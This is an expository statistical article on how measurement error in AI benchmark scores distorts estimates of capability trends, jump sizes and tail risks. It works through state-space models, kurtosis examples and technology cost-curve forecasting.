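# Separating evaluation noise from capability trend: state-space and errors-in-variables models of AI benchmark progress

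## Benchmark scores as noisy readings of a hidden capability

Statisticians separate evaluation noise from capability trend by treating an AI model's benchmark score as an imperfect measurement of an ability that nobody observes directly. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to genetics, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix bugs in real software. Developers publish scores with each new model, and analysts use them to estimate how fast AI is improving and whether it improves smoothly or in leaps.

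Two measures exist largely for that purpose. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Errors in the underlying test results carry over into both measures.

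Researchers often report a score as if it were the capability itself, a habit that Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticises. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, and its score on one mathematics benchmark is only evidence about that. The basic equation keeps the two apart:

observed score = latent capability + measurement error, or yₜ = xₜ + eₜ

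Here xₜ is the latent capability of the model released at step t, expressed on the benchmark's scale as the percentage it would get right on an endless supply of similar questions. The published score is yₜ, and eₜ is the measurement error. Error that averages zero is noise. Most methods for removing noise do not remove bias, which is error that pushes scores in the same direction every time.

### Where the error comes from

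The noise from having a finite set of questions is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all such questions correctly and the benchmark holds a random 500 of them. Each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so it has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The score is the average of 500 independent answers, so its standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true 70%, is √(0.21 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 points. Roughly 95 in 100 such benchmarks would give a score between 66% and 74%.

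If a second model, also truly at 70%, answers its own random 500 questions, the errors in the two scores are independent. The variance of the difference between the scores is then the sum of their variances, so the difference has a standard error of √(2.05² + 2.05²), or 2.9 points. The two models would score 3 or more points apart about 30% of the time, even though they are equally able.

Testing two models on the same questions makes the difference between their scores less noisy, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared error cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired comparison as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·SE_A·SE_B·r), where r is the correlation between the two models' question scores. If each score has a standard error of 2.05 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points when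 r = 0 and 2.05 points when r = 0.5.

The choice of questions is a source of error only when a claim extends beyond those questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Latent capability is the wider notion, so the choice of questions adds error to estimates of it.

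Scores also vary between runs of the same model. Language models pick each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs on SWE-bench Verified for each of twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes chance, did not help because rounding and the batching of requests on the servers still vary. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

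Reruns show only part of the error, though, because they keep the same tasks. One model in that study, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula for 500 random tasks gives a standard error of about 2.15 points at that score. The ratio of the two variances implies that run-to-run randomness makes up about a quarter of the error variance in a single score. The rest comes from which 500 tasks the benchmark contains.

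Reducing even the rerun noise takes many runs. According to the power analysis in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, as summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Newer models still vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports three rounds for each of eight agents, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The top agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, but it came first in all three rounds, and only agents ranked close together swapped places. Noise of this size distorts the estimated gap between two models more than their order.

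An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and a memory of what it has done. Estimates of the size of this effect vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini between a scaffold made for software work and a generalist one. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on everyday tasks in five widely used harnesses and found average scores for each harness between 42.9% and 45.2%. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the five *ShellBench* harnesses are mature general products, though the tasks and models also differ.

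A harness can have a small effect on average but a large effect on a single model. In ShellBench, Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its own average in one harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared harness swaps with plain reruns on 45 hard coding tasks, and each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Yet one harness, OpenCode, trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 with another. These model-specific effects make progress harder to measure because, unlike an offset shared by every model, they do not cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

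Adding questions will not average out such an advantage. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Reliability was at least 0.935 for a fixed pair of model and scaffold on every benchmark reported, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying model. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the model's reliability by at most 0.097, because the evaluators had tried so few scaffolds.

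The same holds for prompts and for judges, the language models that mark open-ended answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors computed the usual way were 53 to 70% too small in two applications, safety and political ideology. On the safety benchmark, the choice of judge was the largest single source of variance. Hardware also affects scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model in the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than with strictly capped ones. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

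Score noise depends on which tasks a benchmark includes as well as how many, since many benchmarks contain families of near-duplicates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 school mathematics problems in two ways. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of 10 templates. The textbook factor by which such clustering inflates the standard deviation is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between problems from one template. With m = 10 and the estimated ρ of 0.74, the factor is 2.8. The measured factor was nearer 3.5, because the 100-template draws used up much of a small pool and so varied less than the formula assumes. The effect is much milder in SWE-bench, whose tasks come from only 12 software projects, because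 two tasks from one project have little more in common than two from different projects.

METR's task suite has a related problem, in that it contains few of the hardest tasks. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task could change the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

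The last source of error is the reference data, meaning the answer keys and marking rules. According to Lee, about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%. These errors mostly cause bias. If a good model never matches a wrong key, its expected score is 0.935 times its true score, and a true gain of 10 points shows up as 9.35. The effect can be much larger on other benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic benchmark, after auditors corrected it. Wrong keys also spread when developers build new benchmarks from old ones, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) documents. Benchmarks that share wrong keys have correlated errors, so averaging their scores reduces error less than it would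 if the errors were independent.

### Surprises that last and surprises that vanish

Progress has real irregularities of its own. One developer finds a better training method, another's large training run disappoints. A second equation describes how capability moves:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + g + wₜ

Each release adds an average gain g plus a surprise wₜ, the process noise. Because the next model starts from xₜ, a surprise in capability stays in the level of every later model. Measurement error enters one reading and leaves with it. A numerical case makes the difference plain. Capability starts at 70 and should rise by 2 points per release, and something adds 3 points to the second reading:

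| What happens at release 2 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 70 | 72 | 74 | +2, +2 |
| Process noise of +3 | 70 | 75 | 77 | +5, +2 |
| Measurement error of +3 | 70 | 75 | 74 | +5, −1 |

A breakthrough and a lucky score look identical at release 2. Only the third score can distinguish them, and in practice that score also contains error.

Contamination makes measurement error harder to distinguish from process noise. If benchmark questions leak into the training data, the score rises without a gain in capability, and the developer may well reuse the same data for the next model. The error then persists as process noise does, and a method that separates the two by persistence will count it as progress.

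A jump is the change from one release or date to the next. Subtracting two readings gives

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = g + wₜ + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

so an observed jump contains the errors of both readings. If the errors are independent, its variance is that of the process noise plus twice that of the measurement error. Let the process noise have a standard deviation of 2 points and each score the 2.05-point standard error from the 500-question example. The variance of an observed jump is 4 + 4.2 + 4.2 = 12.4, and about two thirds of it is measurement error. The error also leaves a trace. It enters one jump with a plus sign and the next with a minus, so a lucky score tends to produce a large jump followed by a small or negative one. Successive jumps in this example have a correlation of about −0.34, against zero without measurement error.

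### Variance, excess kurtosis and tail probability

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much jumps differ but not how the differences are distributed among them. For example, a steady record and a lumpy record of eight jumps can both have a variance of 1. In the steady record, four jumps are 1 above the average jump and four are 1 below it. In the lumpy record, six jumps equal the average, one is 2 above it and one is 2 below it.

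Excess kurtosis distinguishes the two records. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3, so that a normal distribution has a value of zero. The steady record has an average fourth power of 1 and an excess kurtosis of −2, while the lumpy record has an average fourth power of 4 and an excess kurtosis of +1. Two jumps out of eight account for all of that 4, which is why kurtosis estimates from short records are so fragile.

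Tail probability is the chance of a jump larger than a stated size. Suppose nine releases in ten are ordinary, with normally distributed jumps of variance 0.5, and one in ten comes from a wilder distribution of variance 5.5. The mixture has an overall variance of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1, the same as a standard normal distribution:

| | Normal | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 6.75 |
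| Chance of a jump more than 1 above average | 15.9% | 10.4% |
| Chance of a jump more than 3 above average | 0.13% | 1.0% |

The mixture produces fewer moderately large jumps than the normal distribution but over seven times as many very large ones. Across 20 releases, the chance of at least one jump beyond 3 is under 3% for the normal distribution and about 18% for the mixture.

Forecasters of sudden AI progress need that last number. Developers and regulators can plan safeguards around a trend as long as the next model resembles the last, but a single release that skips several steps can catch them unprepared. The average gain and the variance don't give the probability of such a release. Measurement error can bias estimates of that probability up or down, depending on the shape of the error distribution and the size of the errors relative to real progress.

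Four families of method try to undo the damage, and all of them need some handle on how large the errors are.

- State-space models pair the two equations above, one for how hidden capability moves and one for how each score arises from it. The Kalman filter then updates the estimate of capability after every new score, giving noisy scores less weight.
- Errors-in-variables models correct a regression whose explanatory variable is itself measured with error, which in the simplest case flattens the fitted slope. One such technique, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds extra error on purpose, watches how the estimate moves and extrapolates back to zero error.
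- Hierarchical Bayesian models estimate many related quantities at once, such as the abilities of all models and the difficulties of all tasks. A shared distribution pulls the poorly measured ones towards the rest.
- Deconvolution starts from the distribution of observed jumps and a known or estimated distribution of the error, and works back to the distribution of the true jumps.

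## What measurement error does to jump sizes: a simulated series

Measurement error generally raises the chance of seeing a benchmark jump beyond a fixed size, but ordinary error lowers the excess kurtosis of the jumps, and only errors of very uneven size raise it. This supports only part of the common worry that noise makes progress look more erratic than it is, which implies that ignoring measurement error inflates both quantities. A simulated series can test this because the true jumps are known and can be compared with the observed ones.

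The simulation uses the two equations for capability and score, drawing process noise w with variance q and independent measurement errors e with variance r. Unless stated otherwise, one unit is the standard deviation of the process noise, so q = 1, and "above trend" means above the average gain g. The figures below are the values the simulation approaches as the series grows very long, so they follow from algebra and don't depend on any particular run. Results from short series vary widely around these values, and that variation alone can produce fat tails.

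### The trace that error leaves in neighbouring jumps

The variance of an observed jump is q + 2r, the process noise plus the errors in two scores. Neighbouring jumps share one of those errors with opposite signs, so their covariance is −r. Dividing by the variance gives the correlation between neighbouring jumps:

first-order autocorrelation = −r / (q + 2r)

With q = r = 1, the observed jumps have variance 3 instead of 1 and an autocorrelation of −1/3. The share of the observed variance that comes from error is twice the absolute value of the autocorrelation, here two thirds. The autocorrelation approaches its lower limit of −1/2 when the scores are nearly all noise.

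An analyst can also estimate the error variance r and the variance of the true jumps q from the observed jumps. If V is the variance of the observed jumps and C is the covariance of neighbouring jumps, then r = −C and q = V + 2C. Financial statisticians use the same model for share prices. There, the hidden quantity is the price in a perfectly efficient market, and the error comes from the mechanics of trading. Aït-Sahalia and Yu (2009), in *High frequency market microstructure noise estimates and liquidity measures*, show that the estimates of the two variances stay consistent even if the analyst wrongly assumes normal errors, because they depend only on variances and covariances.

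The negative autocorrelation that measurement error produces is easy to see in a long record. *Inference from high-frequency data* (2026) reports an autocorrelation of about −0.35 for very short-interval returns on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, from 2007 to 2011. On the simple model, error would account for 70% of the variance of those returns. The model does not fit perfectly, because the fourth and fifth autocorrelations also differ from zero, whereas independent errors would leave them at zero.

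Benchmark records are far shorter, and with 20 jumps the estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.2, so a true value of −1/3 is hard to distinguish from zero. An analyst therefore usually needs an outside estimate of r, from the number of questions or repeated runs.

### Why normal error of constant size lowers kurtosis

Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. The fourth cumulant is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, minus three times the squared variance. It is zero for a normal distribution, and the fourth cumulant of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their fourth cumulants. If a and b are independent, with mean zero and variances A and B, the average of (a + b)⁴ is the average of a⁴, plus 6AB, plus the average of b⁴. Three times the squared variance of the sum is 3A² + 6AB + 3B². Subtracting this from the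 average of (a + b)⁴ cancels the 6AB terms and leaves the fourth cumulant of a plus that of b.

Write k_jump for the excess kurtosis of the true jumps and k_error for that of a single error. The true jump contributes q²·k_jump to the fourth cumulant. Each of the two errors contributes r²·k_error, because a fourth power ignores the minus sign. Hence

observed excess kurtosis = (q²·k_jump + 2r²·k_error) / (q + 2r)²

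Normal errors have k_error = 0, so they add nothing to the numerator but still enlarge the denominator. With q = r = 1 and a true excess kurtosis of 6, the observed value is 6/9, or 0.67. The astronomer Rimoldini found the same pattern in *Skewness and kurtosis unbiased by Gaussian uncertainties* (Rimoldini, 2013). Among the cumulants up to the fourth, only the variance depends strongly on normal noise of constant size, so the noise shrinks the excess kurtosis by increasing the variance in its denominator.

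When a model scores 70% on 500 random questions, the error from using a finite set of questions is effectively normal, with an excess kurtosis of about −0.0025.

Measurement error makes large jumps appear more often than they occur. If the true jumps are normal with variance 1, the chance of one more than 3 units above trend is 0.13%. Error raises the variance of observed jumps to 3, which gives a standard deviation of 1.73. The chance of observing a jump that large is then 4.2%, about 31 times the true rate.

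Both effects appear together when the true jumps are heavy-tailed. Take the earlier mixture of ordinary releases and a few wilder ones, and add normal errors with r = 1:

| | True jumps | Observed jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 3 |
| Excess kurtosis | 6.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance of a jump more than 3 units above trend | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Chance of a jump more than 3 of its own standard deviations above trend | 1.0% | 0.33% |

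Jumps of more than 3 units are four times as common in the observed series as in the true one. But when each series is scaled by its own standard deviation, large jumps are only a third as common in the observed series, which looks close to normal.

The second distortion can mislead a careful analyst. If she knows that r = 1, she can subtract 2 from the observed variance and correctly get a true variance of 1. But if she then treats the excess kurtosis of 0.75 as close enough to normal, she will put the chance of a true jump beyond 3 units at 0.13%. The real chance is over seven times that, so correcting only the variance turns an overestimate of the risk into an underestimate.

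Rimoldini's matching correction for kurtosis divides the observed fourth cumulant by the square of the corrected variance. In the example with a true value of 6, the observed cumulant is 6 and the corrected variance is 3 − 2 = 1, so the correction recovers the 6. The result is very sensitive to r. Assuming that r is 0.8 gives 3.1, and assuming that it is 1.2 gives 16.7. Rimoldini advises using the correction only with more than about 50 measurements and a signal several times larger than the noise. The simulated series doesn't meet the second condition, because the standard deviation of the true jumps is only 0.71 times that of the error in a jump.

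Dilution also makes heavy tails harder to detect. The usual model for them is the Student t distribution, a bell curve whose tails thicken as a parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, falls. Its excess kurtosis is 6/(ν − 4) for ν above 4, so a value of 6 corresponds to 5 degrees of freedom and a value of 0.67 to 13. Hjort (2026), in *The exact amount of t-ness that the normal model can tolerate*, shows that even when the Student t model is correct, a normal model gives more precise estimates of almost every quantity except the mean if ν is at least 1.458√n, where n is the number of observations. By that rule, the t model becomes more precise at 12 jumps with 5 degrees of freedom and at 80 jumps with 13. Error of the same variance as real progress thus multiplies the data needed by almost seven. These numbers are rough, since Hjort's result is for large samples of independent data and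 noisy jumps are correlated, but few benchmarks have recorded close to 80 successive jumps.

Light-tailed error has a negligible effect on the frequency of large enough jumps. *Fixed-k Tail Regression* (2021), a study of the wealth of the 400 richest Americans, proves that the largest observations keep the same limiting distribution if the errors stay smaller than the true extremes. But benchmark jumps are rarely large enough for this limit to be a good approximation. If the true jumps follow a Student t with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, normal errors with r = 1 make observed jumps beyond 10 units about 1.4 times as common as true ones. The factor falls to 1.08 at 20 units, but a true jump beyond 10 units happens only about once in 40,000 releases.

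### When error inflates kurtosis

Error raises excess kurtosis when a few errors are much larger than the rest. A convenient way to describe this is to let each error be normal but give it its own standard deviation s, which varies from one score to the next. The average fourth power of such an error is 3·E(s⁴), where E stands for the average, and its variance is E(s²). Dividing the first by the square of the second and subtracting 3 gives

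k_error = 3·Var(s²) / E(s²)²

If s never changes, Var(s²) is zero and the errors are normal. In *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures*, Javed (2026) derives a general multivariate result that reduces to this formula for a single variable whose mean does not shift. A few large values of s² have a strong effect because the formula squares their distance from the average.

The extreme case is a gross error, such as a scaffold crashing on half the tasks or a marking script rejecting a valid answer format. Suppose a series has 20 jumps that would all be exactly on trend, but one score is wrong. The error produces one jump above trend and an equal one below it, and the excess kurtosis of the 20 jumps is 7 whatever the size of the error. A single real breakthrough in the same series would give 15. You can't identify the cause from the kurtosis alone, but the reversal after the first jump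 shows that it was an error. Series that keep only record-setting models can hide that reversal, because they drop any model that scores below the record.

A single value can strongly affect kurtosis even in a long record. Davies and Krämer (2016), in *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data*, studied 22,381 daily returns on the S&P 500 and found that removing the largest one cut the kurtosis from 21.51 to 15.37. Instead of kurtosis, they scale the absolute returns by their median, sort them and average the gap between each value and its counterpart under a normal distribution. This measure is close to zero for normal data and 0.316 for the index. A single outlier among thousands barely changes it, though two or three bad scores among 20 would still matter.

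Very uneven errors seem to be common in other sciences. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors normal, 0.27% of pairs of measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than three times their combined uncertainty. The actual share was 7.4% in medicine and 23% in the laboratory comparisons. Student t distributions with about 2 to 3 degrees of freedom, which have infinite kurtosis, best fitted the differences divided by their combined uncertainty. Benchmark scores lie between 0 and 100%, so their errors cannot have infinite kurtosis. Some of the excess in Bailey's data probably reflects researchers understating their uncertainty, and benchmark analysts make the same mistake when they count only the error from the finite number of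 questions.

Pooling jumps from benchmarks of different sizes can create excess kurtosis even if every evaluation was run correctly. On the 500-question benchmark from the earlier example, observed jumps have a variance of 12.4. On a 30-question benchmark with the same true jumps, each score has an error variance of 70, so observed jumps have a variance of 144. If the true jumps are normal, observed jumps on each benchmark are almost exactly normal too. But a histogram that pools equal numbers of jumps from the two benchmarks has an excess kurtosis of 2.1. Dividing each jump by the standard deviation for its own benchmark before pooling avoids this.

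Error also shrinks as scores rise, because its variance, p(1 − p)/n, falls as the true share of correct answers p approaches 100%. For scores spread evenly between 50% and 95%, this adds only about 0.3 to the excess kurtosis of the errors.

Unequal gaps between releases have a similar effect on real progress. If capability gains a variance of 1 per month, a jump over five months has five times the variance of a jump over one month. With half the gaps at one month and half at five, and with the trend removed, error-free jumps have an excess kurtosis of 1.33 even though monthly progress is normally distributed. Normal errors with r = 1 reduce this to 0.48. Many analysts would then divide each jump by its gap to get a monthly rate, which raises the excess kurtosis to 2.06. The size of the error in a score does not depend on the gap, so the division shrinks the error in five-month jumps but not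 in one-month jumps.

The general formula gives an exact condition for inflation. Observed excess kurtosis exceeds the true value only if

k_error > 2·(1 + q/r)·k_jump

Measurement error can make observed jumps heavier-tailed than the true ones. If the true jumps are normal, any positive k_error is enough. If they are already heavy-tailed, the errors need much heavier tails than the jumps. For example, when q = r and the true jumps have an excess kurtosis of 6, the errors need an excess kurtosis above 24. If the errors also have an excess kurtosis of 6, the observed value falls to 2.

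### A heavy tail made of errors

Measurement error can mislead a forecaster by making normally distributed jumps look heavy-tailed. In this example, the true jumps are normal with variance q = 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1, so their variance s² is either 0.25 or 9. The mean of s² is r = 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.125, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 8.75² = 6.89. The mixture formula gives k_error = 3 × 6.89/1.125² = 16.3. Observed jumps therefore have a variance of 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 and an excess kurtosis of 2 × 1.125² × 16.3/3.25² = 3.9, while the true jumps have an excess kurtosis of zero.

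An analyst who takes these jumps at face value may fit a Student t to them. Matching the excess kurtosis requires 6/(ν − 4) = 3.9, or about 5.5 degrees of freedom, and matching the variance sets the scale at 1.44. The table compares this fit with the truth and with a normal distribution of variance 3.25:

| Chance of a jump above trend by more than | 3 units | 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| True jumps | 0.13% | 0.00003% |
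| Observed jumps | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Normal fit to observed jumps | 4.8% | 0.28% |
| Student t fit to observed jumps | 4.3% | 0.76% |

The t distribution describes the observed jumps better than the normal does, and a test of fit would favour it, but it describes progress very poorly. It implies a 14% chance of at least one jump beyond 5 units in 20 releases, while the true chance is about 1 in 175,000. Most of this error comes from the variance. The normal fit already overstates the chance of a 5-unit jump by a factor of nearly 10,000, and the t distribution's extra kurtosis multiplies that by another factor of 2.7.

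When the true jumps are heavy-tailed, the same errors lower the excess kurtosis instead of raising it. If frequent breakthroughs give a true excess kurtosis of 6 and the errors are unchanged, the observed value is (6 + 41.3)/3.25² = 4.5, compared with 3.9 for smooth normal progress. No benchmark record is long enough to distinguish the two values, so the observed kurtosis is almost no evidence of whether progress is smooth or has frequent breakthroughs.

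Knowing the size of the errors is not enough to undo this. Hall and Lahiri (2008), in *Estimation of distributions, moments and quantiles in deconvolution problems*, recover the averages of powers of a hidden quantity by subtracting the contribution of the error. For the fourth power, when the error is symmetric around zero, the rule is:

true fourth moment = observed fourth moment − 6 × (error variance) × (true variance) − (error fourth moment)

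The observed jumps in the worked case have a fourth moment of 73.03. The combined error in a jump has a variance of 2.25 and a fourth moment of 56.53. The fourth moment of the true jumps is therefore 73.03 − (6 × 1 × 2.25) − 56.53 = 3.00, the value for a normal distribution with variance 1.

Suppose the analyst has the right error variance but assumes that the errors are normal. She subtracts 15.19 in the last step instead of 56.53 and gets 44.34, an excess kurtosis of 41, compared with the already inflated 3.9 she had before the correction. The estimate gets worse because her correction removes the errors' variance but attributes all their outliers to real progress. Hall and Lahiri note that the distribution of the hidden quantity is not identifiable unless the analyst assumes a shape for the errors or has extra data, such as repeated measurements. Benchmark reruns provide some of this extra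 data, but they often repeat the same faulty scaffold, so they miss many of the gross errors that matter most here.

### Longer spans

Comparing spans of different lengths is a better way to separate progress from noise. Over k releases the real surprises add up, while the intermediate errors cancel, leaving only the error in the first score and the error in the last. The variance of the observed change is therefore kq + 2r. An analyst who ignores error and multiplies the one-step variance by k gets k(q + 2r), which counts the error k times. For q = r = 1:

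| Releases spanned | True variance | Observed variance | One-step variance × span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 30 |

Suppose a regulator wants to know how likely capability is to end up more than 10 units above trend after ten releases. If all jumps are normal, the true chance is 0.08%. Estimating it from observed ten-release changes gives 0.19%, which is 2.5 times the true chance. Scaling up the one-step variance gives 3.4%, more than 40 times the true chance.

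Price data show the same pattern. *State Space Model of Realized Volatility under the Existence of Dependent Market* (2024) reports the variance of returns over five spans, from 2.345 for 30 seconds to 86.96 for 30 minutes. Multiplying the 30-second variance by 60 to match the longer span gives 140.7, which is 62% more than the measured 30-minute variance.

A graph of variance against span should thus be a straight line with slope q and an intercept of 2r. *Estimating risks in declining populations with poor data* (Holmes, 2001) uses that property to estimate extinction risk from unreliable animal counts. Holmes simulated 1,000 populations over 20 years, so she knew the true variance, and added counting errors with 5 to 20 times the variance of the real fluctuations. For petrels, the variance calculated directly from yearly counts was accurate without counting error. With counting error,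 the median estimate was 4,300 to 6,900% too high, and the estimated probability of a 90% decline was also badly biased.

Estimating the variance from the slope of the line, using running sums of the counts, reduced the petrel overestimate to between 50 and 500%. The resulting decline probabilities were roughly unbiased but varied a lot between simulated populations. When there was no counting error, the method underestimated the petrels' variance because successive running sums overlap.

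Holmes also simulated counts whose accuracy changed every five years, as did their bias in one version, because field methods and staff change over time. Benchmarks have the same problem when evaluators adopt a new scaffold or correct an answer key. Such a change adds a one-time step to the scores, which affects every span that crosses it. Contamination that carries over from one model to the next is harder to remove, because it becomes part of the slope.

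Excess kurtosis is much less useful than variance for this comparison. In the worked case with gross errors, the observed excess kurtosis falls from 3.9 over one release to 1.06 over four and 0.28 over ten. If the scores had no error, it would fall from 3.9 to 0.98 over four releases and 0.39 over ten, which is nearly the same decline. The variance differs far more, rising from 3.25 over one release to 12.25 over ten with gross errors, compared with 32.5 over ten without error.

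## Cost curves of 53 technologies: random walks and short records

Independent measurement error should make successive changes in a record negatively correlated. In yearly cost records for industrial technologies, however, a year in which costs fall faster than usual tends to be followed by another, and this holds for most of the technologies. The records are still a useful comparison for benchmarks because they are nearly as short as benchmark records, and short records distort estimates even when the data contain no error. A model fitted to a short record can show no irregularity where some exists, and normally distributed shocks can look fat-tailed.

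Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. The technologies range from transistors and DNA sequencing to industrial chemicals, beer and milk, and most records cover 10 to 25 years. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs fell by a statistically significant amount, which excluded crude oil and nuclear power, among others. Their test compares the average change with its volatility, so it favours technologies that improved steadily. Some of the costs are really prices, and the figures for television sets are not adjusted for improvements in quality.

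The study uses the natural logarithm of cost, so a change of −0.10 is a fall of about 10%. For each technology, g is the average yearly change and K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Solar modules had g = −0.10 and K = 0.15, and transistors had g = −0.50 and K = 0.24. Technologies that improved faster also had more volatile costs, and across all 53, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (−g).

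### A random walk or a line with noise

Analysts usually fit such data with a straight line plus noise:

yₜ = a + g·t + eₜ

Farmer and Lafond chose a random walk with drift instead:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + g + wₜ

In the terms of the simulated series, the line has only measurement error and the random walk has only process noise. If solar modules come in 20% cheaper than expected one year, the line predicts a return to the old path, while the random walk starts from the new price. Uncertainty around a known line is the same for next year as for 20 years ahead, but in a random walk it grows as the shocks accumulate.

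Statistical tests can in principle tell the two apart, but they have little power on 15 or 20 data points, so Farmer and Lafond relied on forecasting performance. An earlier study by Nagy and colleagues fitted lines to a similar dataset, and its short-term forecasts were less accurate on average than Farmer and Lafond's.

They tested the random walk by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated g and K from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The estimate of g is the last cost minus the first, divided by five, so it depends on two data points.

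The count of 6,391 forecasts overstates the evidence, because the fitting windows overlap and long records supply far more forecasts than short ones. US milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of them. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight does not change the results qualitatively. To account for the overlap, they simulated thousands of artificial copies of the dataset, ran the same forecasts on each, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

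### How fast forecast errors grow

If costs follow the random walk with independent normal shocks, the expected size of the errors has a simple formula. Let E be the forecast error τ years ahead, m the number of yearly changes used for fitting, and K̂ the estimate of K from those m changes. Then

average of (E / K̂)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which add one unit of variance a year. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend. The forecast repeats that error every year, so its contribution to the squared error grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as m grows. The factor in front comes from having to estimate K, and it is 2 when m is 5.

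For a forecast one year ahead with m = 5, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 0.2) = 2.4. For twenty years ahead, it gives 2 × (20 + 80) = 200, so a typical error is about 14 times the yearly volatility. Most of the 200 comes from error in estimating the trend. Fitting on 16 changes instead of five would reduce the 200 to about 52. The actual forecast errors also fell with longer windows, roughly as expected if each technology's rate of improvement were stable.

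The real errors also grew with the horizon in the shape the formula predicted, but they were about twice as large, so the shocks could not be independent.

### Shocks that carry over

To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond used a model called IMA(1,1), in which each change depends on the current shock v and on part of the previous one:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = g + vₜ + θ·vₜ₋₁

Some of this year's surprise repeats next year if θ is positive and reverses if θ is negative. The correlation between consecutive changes is θ/(1 + θ²), and changes further apart are uncorrelated.

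A random walk observed with independent error fits this description exactly, because only neighbouring changes share an error. For normal shocks, two models with the same variance and correlations are the same model. In the simulated series, the correlation between neighbouring changes was −1/3 when the process noise variance q equalled the error variance r. Setting θ/(1 + θ²) = −1/3 gives θ² + 3θ + 1 = 0, and the solution between −1 and 1 is θ = −0.38.

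*Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012), a paper on a share-trading rule, derives the general conversion. With s = q/r (the paper's text defines the ratio upside down, but the formula needs it this way round),

θ = (√(s² + 4s) − 2 − s) / 2

| Process noise variance ÷ error variance | θ |
|---|---|
| No error | 0 |
| 4 | −0.17 |
| 1 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | −0.73 |
| No process noise | −1 |

Independent error can therefore only produce a θ between −1 and 0. Yet 35 of the 45 technologies with usable estimates had a positive θ, and the average was 0.27.

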